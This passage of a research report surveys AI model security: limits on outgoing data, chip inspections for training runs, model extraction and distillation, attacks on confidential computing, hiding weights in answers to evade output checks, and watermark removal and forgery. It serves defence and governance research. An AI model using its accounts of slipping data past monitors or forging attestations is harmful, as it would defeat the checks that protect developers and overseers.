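This is why RAND's higher security levels and the SL5 draft both propose limiting outgoing data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than ten gigabytes, whatever method they used. Few other defences offer a guarantee that holds against unknown attacks. This guarantee assumes that all outgoing data pass through the meter, so it doesn't cover someone who walks out with a disk.

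The minimum number of days needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the daily limit on outgoing data, and a company can't set that limit below what its users legitimately receive. If 1,000 researchers inside a company use a one-terabyte model and each receives a megabyte of text a day, which is more than most people could read, they need one gigabyte a day in total. At that limit, stealing the model would take at least 1,000 days, by which time it would probably be obsolete. A public service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would need a limit 1,000 times as high, and the same model could be stolen in a single day.

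Real services can be close to the second case. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that data centres serving AI models often move hundreds of gigabytes a day. At 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who can use the whole allowance needs ten days to steal a one-terabyte model. The paper also estimates that checking the answers for hidden data could stretch a one-day theft to more than 200 days.

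A thief who has to hide stolen data among real answers would get much less than that. A participant in the online discussion *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considers a thief who hides 128 bytes in every user session. At ten million sessions a month, stealing a 0.64-terabyte model would take more than 40 years. At a billion sessions a month, it would take about five months. A supporter of upload limits replies that they make sense only if a company's total output is comparable in size to the weights, and considers this reasonably likely for a company's most capable model. That seems right for a model with few users but doubtful for a popular one.

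The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues explicitly makes the same assumption, that the weights are substantially larger than the necessary output, and says that a company needs other controls if they aren't. It also suggests ways to reduce the output, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area, or sending a summary of many results instead of the results themselves.

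Compression could slow theft further. A common program shrinks text to about a third of its size, and existing methods that use a language model to predict the next word reach about a tenth. Rinberg and colleagues reached about 3 per cent by first asking the model to rewrite its answer concisely. If all 1,000 gigabytes in the earlier example were text, their method would reduce the daily need to 30 gigabytes and extend the theft from one day to 33. Compression would save much less on pictures and video because services normally compress them already.

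In the most extreme method, a weak model asks a strong one ten yes-or-no questions and then writes the reply. Of the problems that the weak model had got wrong and the strong one right, the weak model then solved between 7 and 72 per cent, depending on the subject. However, it did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions. Most of the gain therefore came from reconsidering the problem, and ten bits of answers from the strong model do not yet replace access to it.

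Thieves can also compress the weights. Weights are harder to compress than text, but a thief may accept a slightly damaged copy, and researchers are looking for more compact forms. Smaller models are easier to steal because they take less time to transfer. At the same rate, a 100-gigabyte model takes a tenth as long as a 1-terabyte one. If a company halves the size of its model without reducing its traffic, a data limit gives half as much protection.

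### The chips behind a large training run

A training run at California's threshold uses 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the run would take about 1.16 million chip-days at full speed. In practice, chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other, so the table also shows the result at 40 per cent of full speed, a figure chosen for illustration.

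| H100 chips | Days at full speed | Days at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 116 | 289 |
| 30,000 | 39 | 96 |
| 100,000 | 12 | 29 |

A chip three times as fast would cut every figure to a third. For now, a run of this size takes either a very large number of chips or a very long time. An organisation with 4,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation would need about two years.

Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the built-in software of AI chips should save a copy of part of the model's weights at random moments, together with a short code that would reveal any later change to the copy. For each copy, the chip's owner would have to produce a record of the training that led to it. Inspectors would visit a random selection of chips, check them for tampering, read the codes and compare them with the owner's records.

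They would not have to visit every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose that one chip in 1,000 was used in a violation and inspectors examine 3,000 chips at random. Each inspected chip has a 0.999 chance of not having been used, so the chance that none of the 3,000 was used is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding the violation. In a large stock, the sample size needed depends on the share of chips used in the violation and hardly at all on the total number of chips.

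Large runs are easier to catch than this example suggests. In a country with a million H100s, 0.1 per cent is 1,000 chips, which would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent of full speed. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, or 2.9 per cent of the stock, and inspectors would need to sample only about 100. Using fewer chips for longer wouldn't help the cheat much, because a longer run gives inspectors more opportunities to find one of them.

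Shavit applied similar reasoning worldwide. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The calculation assumes that chips run at full speed, which is the hardest case for inspectors because a cheat whose chips ran less efficiently would need more chips.

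The simple formula assumes that every chip used in an illegal run holds incriminating evidence. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 5 per cent will have saved none in a given month, and the chance of detection falls from 95 per cent to 94. If each saves one every 100 days, the chance falls to 54 per cent. Copies from early in a run are also not evidence of a violation, because a run that stopped there would have been legal. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the permitted size.

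Preventing forged records matters more. If a cheat could forge the records on half of the chips used to break the rules well enough to fool inspectors, the chance of detection in the first example would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. If the cheat could forge the records on all of those chips, the chance would fall to zero. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors noticing the physical damage this usually causes.

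If the chips used to break the rules are not on the register, their share of the declared chips is zero, and a sample of any size will miss them. Smuggled or otherwise undeclared chips therefore weaken this method more than almost any flaw in the sampling. Exemptions do too, because inspections would prove nothing about the exempt chips. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would have to exempt some chips.

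Inspectors would also face false alarms. If one honest chip in 10,000 had a damaged or puzzling record, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one such chip about a quarter of the time. A treaty would need a procedure for investigating these chips before anyone announced a violation.

### What proofs settle and what they leave to experiment

Europe's marking code calls for marks that withstand deliberate removal. The impossibility theorem implies that, for text and probably for pictures, no company can promise this against an attacker who can judge quality and make enough changes. The requirement therefore only makes sense up to some level of attacker skill and effort, which regulators would have to specify before anyone could test for it. Further research can make attacks harder, but it cannot produce a watermark that resists every attacker of this kind.

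Proofs of secrecy are more provisional because they assume that certain problems are hard, which nobody has proved. Confidence in such assumptions can change quickly. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack on lattice-based encryption that surprised one of the researchers who reviewed it, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The attack is far too demanding to carry out, and it concerns lattices, not the problems behind the watermarks described here. A company that relies on a newer conjecture should still be ready to replace its scheme.

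The calculations depend on measurements. Companies know how much data their services send out, but outsiders mostly don't, so they cannot tell whether a limit on that data would protect a particular model for a day or for three years. To learn a detector's false-flag rate, researchers have to test it on the people it will be used on. They also have to find out how much real users edit a text before posting it, and how long a skilled attacker needs to forge a chip's records. If removing a watermark takes an hour of work per page, most people who cheat will still get caught, even though the theorem is true.

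## Experiments on stealing and copying models

A proof can show that an attack is possible without showing what it costs. Several research teams have measured that cost by attacking commercial services, server chips or small models of their own, and others have measured how much a defence raises it. Most worked on small budgets. If a low-budget attack gets past a defence, a richer attacker can presumably do the same, but a defence that stops a few academics may not stop an intelligence service.

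### Recovering weights through queries

In the best-known extraction experiment, published in early 2024 as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. The researchers used only the API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. The recovered numbers were almost identical to the originals, apart from a mathematical transformation that the attack could not determine.

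The team also learned the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, then a current product. A model's width gives a rough idea of its size. They estimated that the queries needed to extract the last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version of the model and $8,000 for another, but they did not extract either layer, to keep the weights secure.

One layer is only a small part of a usable model. In the open-weight model LLaMA 65B, the corresponding layer holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it. Their result mattered mainly because nobody had taken exact weights from a deployed model of this kind before.

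OpenAI gave permission for the test, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack relied on features that let customers see and adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. Removing those features hurts developers who use them to control a model's output. A milder defence forbids customers from using both features in one request, but this makes the attack only about ten times as expensive, so a $20 theft would cost $200. Many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

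The attacker in this experiment was an ordinary customer with no inside knowledge. The team did not test an attacker who had an accomplice on the staff or could measure the server's timing. Later work, such as *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), studied the theft of commercial embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers. No published experiment appears to have recovered all the weights of a commercial language model through queries.

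### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who wants a model's abilities may not need its weights. Libon and colleagues note that models distilled from leading reasoning models can do well on mathematics and coding tests at a fraction of the original training cost. It is less clear how deep the copied ability goes. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites an experiment by Lippmann and Yang in which much of the distilled model's improvement came from imitating the style of the original model's reasoning. This imitation was enough to improve the distilled model's reasoning drastically.

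Safeguards seem to transfer less well. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites research in which distilled models often lost the safety training of the original. That research gives some independent support to Anthropic's prediction about copies of Claude.

Providers can limit how many questions a customer asks and look for groups of accounts that work together. Outsiders have published little about how well these measures work, since only the providers have the account data. The campaigns Anthropic reported averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. A per-account limit strict enough to stop such a campaign would therefore block many legitimate customers first. Detecting links between accounts is more promising, if it rarely flags legitimate customers.

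Researchers have tested altered outputs much more thoroughly. Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, steers a model towards words that should make its answers poor training material but keep them useful to readers. In the original test, it reduced the accuracy of a copy trained on those answers by about 40 per cent, but it also reduced the accuracy of the answers customers received by 20 per cent. The attacker in that test asked each question once and trained on every answer.

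Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with slightly more determined attackers. They used the same small models and 5,231 school mathematics problems, and tested the defence at five strengths.

- An attacker who tidied up the collected answers, without sending any more queries, recovered much of the lost accuracy.
- With twice as many queries as problems, the attacker recovered almost all of it at the three weakest settings.
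- With one additional API feature and a larger number of queries, the attacker recovered almost all of it at every setting. Some providers offer this feature, and Anthropic has removed it from its recent models.

The stronger settings also made the model wrong more often, so an honest customer would have to repeat some queries. Libon and colleagues estimated how many queries such a customer would need and gave the attacker the same number. With that many queries, the attacker's copy was nearly as accurate as it would have been without the defence. A provider cannot fix this with a tighter query limit, because any limit that stopped the attacker would also stop the customer from getting correct answers.

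Libon and colleagues conclude that a claim about such a defence should specify how many queries the attacker can make, how many different questions the attacker has and which API features are available.

Protecting a model against distillation can make its answers harder to read as well as less accurate. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that antidistillation sampling sometimes gave a correct final answer after reasoning that changed language halfway or contained meaningless fragments. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that stronger protection often makes answers less accurate and less natural. Both papers propose methods intended to produce cleaner text, but a provider should rely on such a method only if it has withstood attackers who adapt to it.

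*Antidistillation is Cheap* proposes changing the style of the reasoning only when the system judges a query to be malicious. This spares most customers, but the protection depends on how accurately the system identifies malicious queries. It would miss copiers who pass as normal customers, and it would give altered reasoning to any customer it mistook for a copier.

Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have used a blunter method, showing customers summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full text. Summaries give a copier less to train on, but they make it harder for users to check how the model reached its answer. Much of the research on altered reasoning protects text that these providers have stopped showing. Leaked source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code also revealed that the company's API inserted descriptions of invented tools into some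 sessions, which Libon and colleagues regard as another defence against distillation.

A provider can also add a watermark to its model's outputs that carries over into a copy trained on them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites a model's reasoning both to hinder such training and to embed a watermark. The watermark cannot prevent copying, but it may help prove afterwards that copying took place.

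None of these tests simulated an attack by a company with thousands of accounts, months of time and a large model of its own to train. In Libon and colleagues' test, the student model had 3 billion parameters and the teacher 7 billion, and both worked on one kind of problem. An attacker with more money could buy more queries, and more queries weakened the defence. Nobody has measured how much of a frontier model's ability on long software tasks a copy would acquire.

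### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

A person with access to the data centre can try to steal a model's weights from a server's memory. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory and produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. An AI company can check the attestation remotely before sending its weights to someone else's machine.

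In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on this protection, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three required physical access to the server, because the attacker had to attach a small device to its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham. Their device, which the university says costs less than €50, let them read and change memory protected by Intel's SGX system. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed the encrypted data, but this exposed secret keys, including those that sign attestations.

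Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the current type and to the newest protection from Intel and AMD. The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000. The attacker also needed control of the server's operating system.

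Chuang and colleagues extracted the signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and could forge attestations that looked genuine. They also passed Nvidia's check for AI chips by presenting a real attestation from a different computer while their own computer ran the work without protection. An AI company that relied on such a check could have sent its weights to an unprotected machine.

The chip makers did not dispute these results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain outside what the company promises to prevent, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, for the same reason. A setting on Intel's newer processors gives some additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. However, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no software update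 can change how current processors encrypt memory, so a full fix will require new chips.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) objected to the makers' answer, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to cover. The makers are right about what their documents promise, but many customers buy the technology because they want more protection than that.

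How much this matters depends on who runs the data centre. An AI company that runs its own can keep strangers away from the servers with guards, cameras and locked cages, and use confidential computing to add protection against hackers who break in over the network. A company that rents machines has to trust the provider's staff. In verification plans for international agreements, the operator is the party under suspicion, and it has unlimited physical access, control of the operating system and a motive to cheat. In that case, attestations from today's server processors are weak evidence unless inspectors also watch the machines.

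Some services have responded by checking that a processor is in a known, secure building or by accepting only particular processors on an approved list. This can work well when a customer trusts a large cloud company, but it doesn't help much when the suspect owns the building.

Software-only attacks are more awkward for chip makers, because the makers promise to protect against them. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud company can read a customer's protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that its researchers used software alone to extract a root secret behind AMD's attestations on an older generation of server chip. AMD repairs flaws it considers within scope, as *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* shows. It has also made exceptions to its rule on physical access. For example, AMD's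 *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* provides updates, as an extra precaution, against an attack that requires such access.

The attackers in the physical experiments were academics with a soldering iron and control of one server. Their main targets included blockchain services. They did not try to steal a frontier model's weights, and they did not break the encryption inside Nvidia's chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out that this encryption has had less outside scrutiny because it is proprietary and hard to inspect.

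### What the protection costs in speed

Companies will use confidential computing more readily if it doesn't slow their chips much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares a server's performance with confidential computing on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) makes a similar comparison on an older chip in Google's cloud.

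| Chip and task | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, answering queries, well-tuned software | About 1–3% |
| Nvidia B200, answering queries, poorly suited software or workload | 30–40% |
| Eight Nvidia B200s, training | 10–13% |
| One Nvidia H100, answering queries, smaller model | 15% |
| One Nvidia H100, answering queries, larger model | 17% |

Wang and colleagues give the two H100 figures as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed, whereas the figures in the table are percentages of the normal speed. Users of the H100 also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word of an answer.

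The difference between 1 and 40 per cent on the same type of chip comes mostly from software. Encryption adds a small delay each time the main processor sends the AI chip an instruction, and well-tuned software reduces the total delay by bundling many instructions. Training is harder to speed up because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data. At the measured slowdown, a 100-day training run would take 11 to 15 days longer. However, Asad and Grunseid used only eight chips in a single server, and a frontier run also has to move data between thousands of servers.

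Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers think the protection has little overhead. Their method is sound because only the protection changed between runs, and they report the bad results along with the good ones. Neither team tested whether the protection kept anyone out. For a company with well-tuned software, speed is now less of a concern than whether confidential computing protects against the people who run the data center.

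### Checking answers for hidden weights

A hacker who controls the server of a popular service could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by choosing one suitable word over another at certain points, and readers would not notice. A limit on outgoing data would give little protection if the service sends out a very large amount of text.

Rinberg and colleagues designed a check for this. The random numbers that decide a model's choice among likely words come from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick almost exactly the same words. The company therefore records every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted computer checks a random sample. Checking an answer takes less computation than producing it, because the second computer can process all the words of an existing answer at once.

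The match is never perfect, because tiny rounding differences between chips can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In these experiments about 2 per cent of tokens were uncertain for this reason, and a thief would have to hide data among them. On an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information that could leak to less than 0.5 per cent of what could leak without it. The estimate that a one-day theft could take more than 200 days comes from this result.

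That figure is a calculated upper limit. Rinberg and colleagues counted how many different words the checker would have accepted at each point and assumed that a thief could make full use of them. Because the limit doesn't depend on guessing the thief's method, it is more convincing than a test against one particular trick. It holds only if the checking computer can be trusted, nobody can tamper with the records or predict the sample, and the thief has no other way to get data out.

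The paper gives the false alarm rate as less than 1 per cent in one place and less than 0.01 per cent in another. A rate of 1 per cent would produce up to five false flags on average in a 500-token answer. At 0.01 per cent, there would be up to one in every 20 such answers on average, which a security team could perhaps tolerate.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an alarm that goes off at the first token in the 2025 check's most suspicious class. The 2025 paper had not specified how to combine evidence from many answers, so this rule was the 2026 paper's own interpretation. Across 250 answers, the alarm went off for nearly every harmless series and never for a simple attacker. No company could have used this alarm, though the calculated limit on leakage may still hold.

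Their replacement adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent. It detected the simple attacker, who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. The tests produced no false alarms. This is a large improvement. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which has an obvious use for the method.

An attacker who knew the seed did better by changing a word only where a harmless rounding difference could have changed it too. The new method caught the fastest leaks on two of the four models, but it caught none within 250 answers on the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier headline result. Harmless differences were common enough on that model to hide the theft.

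The undetected leaks were very slow, at no more than about 0.03 bits per token. If a service sent out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day and every answer carried hidden data at that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years, assuming four bytes per token. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length used in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method cannot stop small secrets from leaking, so keys and passwords need a different defence.

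Both studies used open-weight models of modest size. Neither tested the check on a live commercial service or against an attacker who had corrupted the computer running the check. The alarm has to be recalibrated when the company changes its servers or its customers start asking different kinds of questions.

### No public test of a full state attack

These experiments cover only a few of the 38 routes that RAND listed, and they test each one separately. An intelligence service could combine several. It might bribe a technician to attach a device that steals keys from a server, use the keys to get into the network, and then take the weights out on a disk. The technician's access would defeat the confidential computing, and the disk would bypass the output check. The company would then lose its model even if each defence worked as its designers intended.

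No public experiment has tested an attack like this on a working AI laboratory. Researchers would need permission to recruit staff, tamper with deliveries and spend months or years inside the laboratory's systems, and the laboratory would have good reasons to keep the results secret. Claims that a laboratory could withstand such an attack therefore rest on expert judgement about its defences, as RAND's security levels do.

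Smaller tests would still be informative. A company could build a copy of one of its server rooms with worthless weights in it, give a hired team a month to steal them with the help of one corrupt technician, and publish only whether the weights got out and how long the guards took to notice.

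## Experiments on tracing content and models to their source

Some watermarks are already in everyday use. Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company has also marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 use a version of Google's text watermark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Outsiders can't see these services' settings or secret keys, so most independent tests of the text watermark use Google's open-source version on smaller models.

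### Twenty million answers from Gemini

SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses a secret key to choose among them in a series of knockout rounds. In the version Google uses, the watermark doesn't change the probability of any particular answer, averaged over all possible keys.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without a watermark. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01 and 0.02 per cent, well within chance variation.

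This live test of 20 million responses measured only whether users liked the answers. It is good evidence that a company can watermark text without annoying its customers, but not that the mark withstands an attacker. The team measured detection separately, on smaller open-weight models, where SynthID-Text outperformed two rival watermarks. They put their tests of editing and paraphrasing in a supplement, and they acknowledge that paraphrasing weakens the mark.

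Google ran the test itself, but independent work on other models suggests the same conclusion. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) gave 500 questions to each of two open-weight models and found that the watermark changed the prose no more than changing the random seed did. With the watermark, the share of correct answers on programming problems fell by 3.1 percentage points for one model and did not measurably change for the other.

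### How often detectors find an intact watermark

Nemecek and colleagues also measured detection, as did *Watermark under Fire* (2024), a benchmark of ten text watermarks. Tamim and Khan (2026) asked in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* whether watermark evidence would meet US federal court standards. The table gives their results for SynthID-Text.

| Test | State of the text | Marked texts detected | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
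|---|---|---|---|
| *Watermark under Fire* | Unaltered | 99.8% | 1% |
| *Watermark under Fire* | Synonyms replaced | 92% | 1% |
| *Watermark under Fire* | Lightly paraphrased | 65% | 1% |
| *Watermark under Fire* | More heavily paraphrased | 50% | 1% |
| *Watermark under Fire* | Translated and translated back | 23% | 1% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Unaltered prose, 200 tokens | 39% | 1% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Unaltered prose, 400 tokens | 56–59% | 1% |
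| Tamim and Khan | Unaltered | 20% (6 of 30) | 5.4% |

Detection rates for unaltered text range from 20 to 99.8 per cent for nominally the same watermark, probably in part because some of the text was more predictable. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can make it more predictable still, which leaves the watermark fewer choices. If so, the best models may be among the hardest to watermark.

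The studies also used different detectors. Nemecek and colleagues used a basic one that averages the scores of all tokens, although Google also supplies a trained version. Tamim and Khan used one that could return "uncertain", and it did so for all 24 marked texts it missed. Google and Anthropic may well do better with detectors tuned to their own models, but neither has published its detector's error rates at scale.

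Watermarks are much harder to detect in computer code. Nemecek and colleagues tested a detector on pairs of marked and unmarked programs, and it scored the marked one higher only 55 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Anthropic also says that code generally carries less of its watermark than other text.

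### Removing and forging text watermarks

Light editing does little damage to SynthID-Text's watermark. *ByteMark* (2026) tested it after deleting about 15 per cent of the words in some texts and adding random tokens to others. Marked texts still scored higher than human ones more than 99.8 per cent of the time. The paper notes that such good separation doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold chosen for unedited text.

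Paraphrasing does far more damage, though two studies seem to disagree about how much. Tamim and Khan report that 58 of 59 paraphrases removed a SynthID-Text watermark that the detector had found in the original. In *Vaporizer* (2026), the best attack succeeded 14 per cent of the time.

Both figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The detector had found the watermark in only six of the original texts, so the 59 paraphrases came from at most six texts. *Vaporizer* counted an attack as successful only if the text's score fell below 0.5. Unmarked text scores about 0.5 on average, so about half of all texts with no watermark would have counted as failed attacks. The middle of the range in *Watermark under Fire* is a better guide to the effect of a moderate paraphrase, but a strong modern model may damage the watermark more. According to Tamim and Khan, a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought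 every method in that benchmark below 30 per cent.

Some watermarks resist paraphrasing better than others. One with a single fixed list of favoured words kept a detection rate of 88 per cent under the heavier paraphrase that cut SynthID-Text's rate to 50 per cent. But Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders can work out a fixed list more easily.

The number of false flags also depends on the watermark's design. *VOW* (2026) ran several detectors on a million unmarked texts, at a setting that should have produced ten false flags. One version of the green-list watermark produced ten, but another produced 136. A company should therefore check a calculated error rate against real text before it accuses anyone.

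Someone may also want to add a watermark, for instance to make an authentic document look machine-written. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) measured how much access to a detector helps attackers. When they could see everything inside the detector, they removed nearly all marks and forged marks with up to 79 per cent success. When they received only yes-or-no answers, forgery did no better than chance. Those answers let them remove a mark with fewer changes to the text, but every attempt required a query, and a provider could limit queries.

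These results support companies' caution in sharing their text detectors. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, eligible regulators, police forces, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers can apply to use its detector, as can some business customers. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) points out that Google's deployed detectors return only a yes-or-no verdict, which makes independent testing difficult. The paper suggests giving accredited organisations the underlying scores. That seems a reasonable compromise if there is a body to accredit them.

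### Removing image watermarks

Pictures contain far more data than a paragraph of text, so they have more room for a robust mark. Gowal and colleagues used 10,000 images and 30 everyday changes, such as compression, rotation and altered colours, to test the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners. It detected 99.98 per cent of the marked images, and 99.72 per cent when each change was at its most severe setting, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The best rival detected 83 per cent at the most severe settings. Google's own researchers ran this comparison, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

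The largest public test of watermark removal was the "Erasing the Invisible" contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* records 298 teams and 2,722 submissions. The top five teams removed the watermarks from at least 89 per cent of the images on average and kept the visual quality high. Keeping the type of watermark secret gave almost no protection against the winning team, whose entries Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) describe in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*. After the team's attacks, the detectors found 3.7 per cent of the watermarks when the team knew the type and 4.3 per cent when it didn't.

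The contest result does not apply directly to Google's system. One of the contest's targets was a modified version of StegaStamp, a research watermark, and in Google's severe test the standard StegaStamp survived only about 67 per cent of the time even without an attacker. *MarkNull* (2026) tested removal attacks on SynthID-Image itself and reports that the watermark withstood one but failed against more advanced ones. The test used only 20 images, which is enough to show that removal is possible but too few to estimate the success rate reliably. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

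Removing watermarks does have drawbacks. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) retested UnMarker, a well-known removal tool, on one research watermark. At best, UnMarker cut detection to 18 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a general-purpose image model. But according to *DeMark* (2026), UnMarker noticeably reduces image quality and can take five minutes per picture. A fraudster with one fake can wait that long, but an operation cleaning 10,000 pictures on one machine would need about 35 days at that rate.

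Trying to remove a watermark may also leave new evidence. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that recognised images processed by any of six removal tools with about 98 per cent accuracy. It even recognised images from a tool that had removed only 2 of 186 watermarks. Investigators could use such a detector to find images whose watermarks someone has tried to remove, but it was trained on the same six tools and might miss images processed by others.

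### How signed metadata works

Under the C2PA standard, signed metadata works roughly as follows.

1. A program that creates a picture calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture.
2. It writes a record containing the hash, the name of the program and a statement that AI made the picture.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.
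4. If someone edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program can add its own signed record and refer to the earlier one.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures. If anything has changed since the last signature, the check fails.

Forging a company's record would require its secret key, so a valid signature is strong evidence of who signed the file, but it doesn't prove that the signer told the truth. Ordinary actions can also strip the record without breaking the cryptography, and Anthropic lists screenshots, re-saving and format conversion among them. A file without a record looks the same whether someone deleted the record to deceive people, a website discarded it or no program ever wrote one.

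Watermarks and metadata complement each other when they are lost by accident. Suppose that 40 per cent of shared pictures keep their metadata and 95 per cent keep their watermark, and that the losses are unrelated. Then 97 per cent keep at least one. Using both helps much less against someone who sets out to remove them, because deleting the metadata adds only seconds to the work of removing the watermark.

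Nemecek and colleagues cite research showing that editing can also make a file's signed record contradict its watermark. For example, an editing program might sign a new record that doesn't mention AI for a picture that still carries an AI watermark. Someone checking the picture then needs a rule for deciding which to believe. Europe's marking code asks for both a signed record and a watermark.

Gowal and colleagues explored a third layer, in which the company stores a compact description of every image it generates. A picture with a forged watermark would match nothing in the store. Unlike a watermark, this layer tends to fail by finding false matches, which become more common as the store grows. The company would probably have to delete old entries, and it could then no longer confirm that it had generated the older pictures.

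### Detectors that need no watermark

Detectors that look for the style of AI output need no help from the developer and can in principle recognise output from any model, but they have performed poorly on text. Nemecek and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. People can also evade such tools by paraphrasing or by asking the model for a different style. Dathathri and colleagues say that these detectors do badly on kinds of text they haven't seen and may have to be retrained as models write more like people.

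The high detection rates in *Watermark under Fire* are weak evidence that its general detector would recognise AI text among real people's essays. Without any secret key, the detector recognised 97 to 99.9 per cent of marked texts, depending on the watermark, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unmarked ones. But all the marked texts came from one small model, and ChatGPT wrote the unmarked ones as a stand-in for human writing, so the detector may only have learned to tell the two models apart.

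A test of image detection has a similar weakness. *Beyond Generation* (2026) asked Gemini to judge pictures that Gemini had made. Gemini recognised all of them, even after the researchers had removed the visible logo and SynthID. The paper suggests that the removal probably amplified flaws in the pictures, which would have made them easier to recognise. A high score on a generator's own pictures is also weak evidence of how well the detector would do on another generator's pictures.

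### Recognising a model and its descendants

To make its model traceable, a developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. Dathathri and colleagues describe a closely related technique, in which trigger phrases make a watermark appear, and note that it is mainly used to identify unauthorised use of a model.

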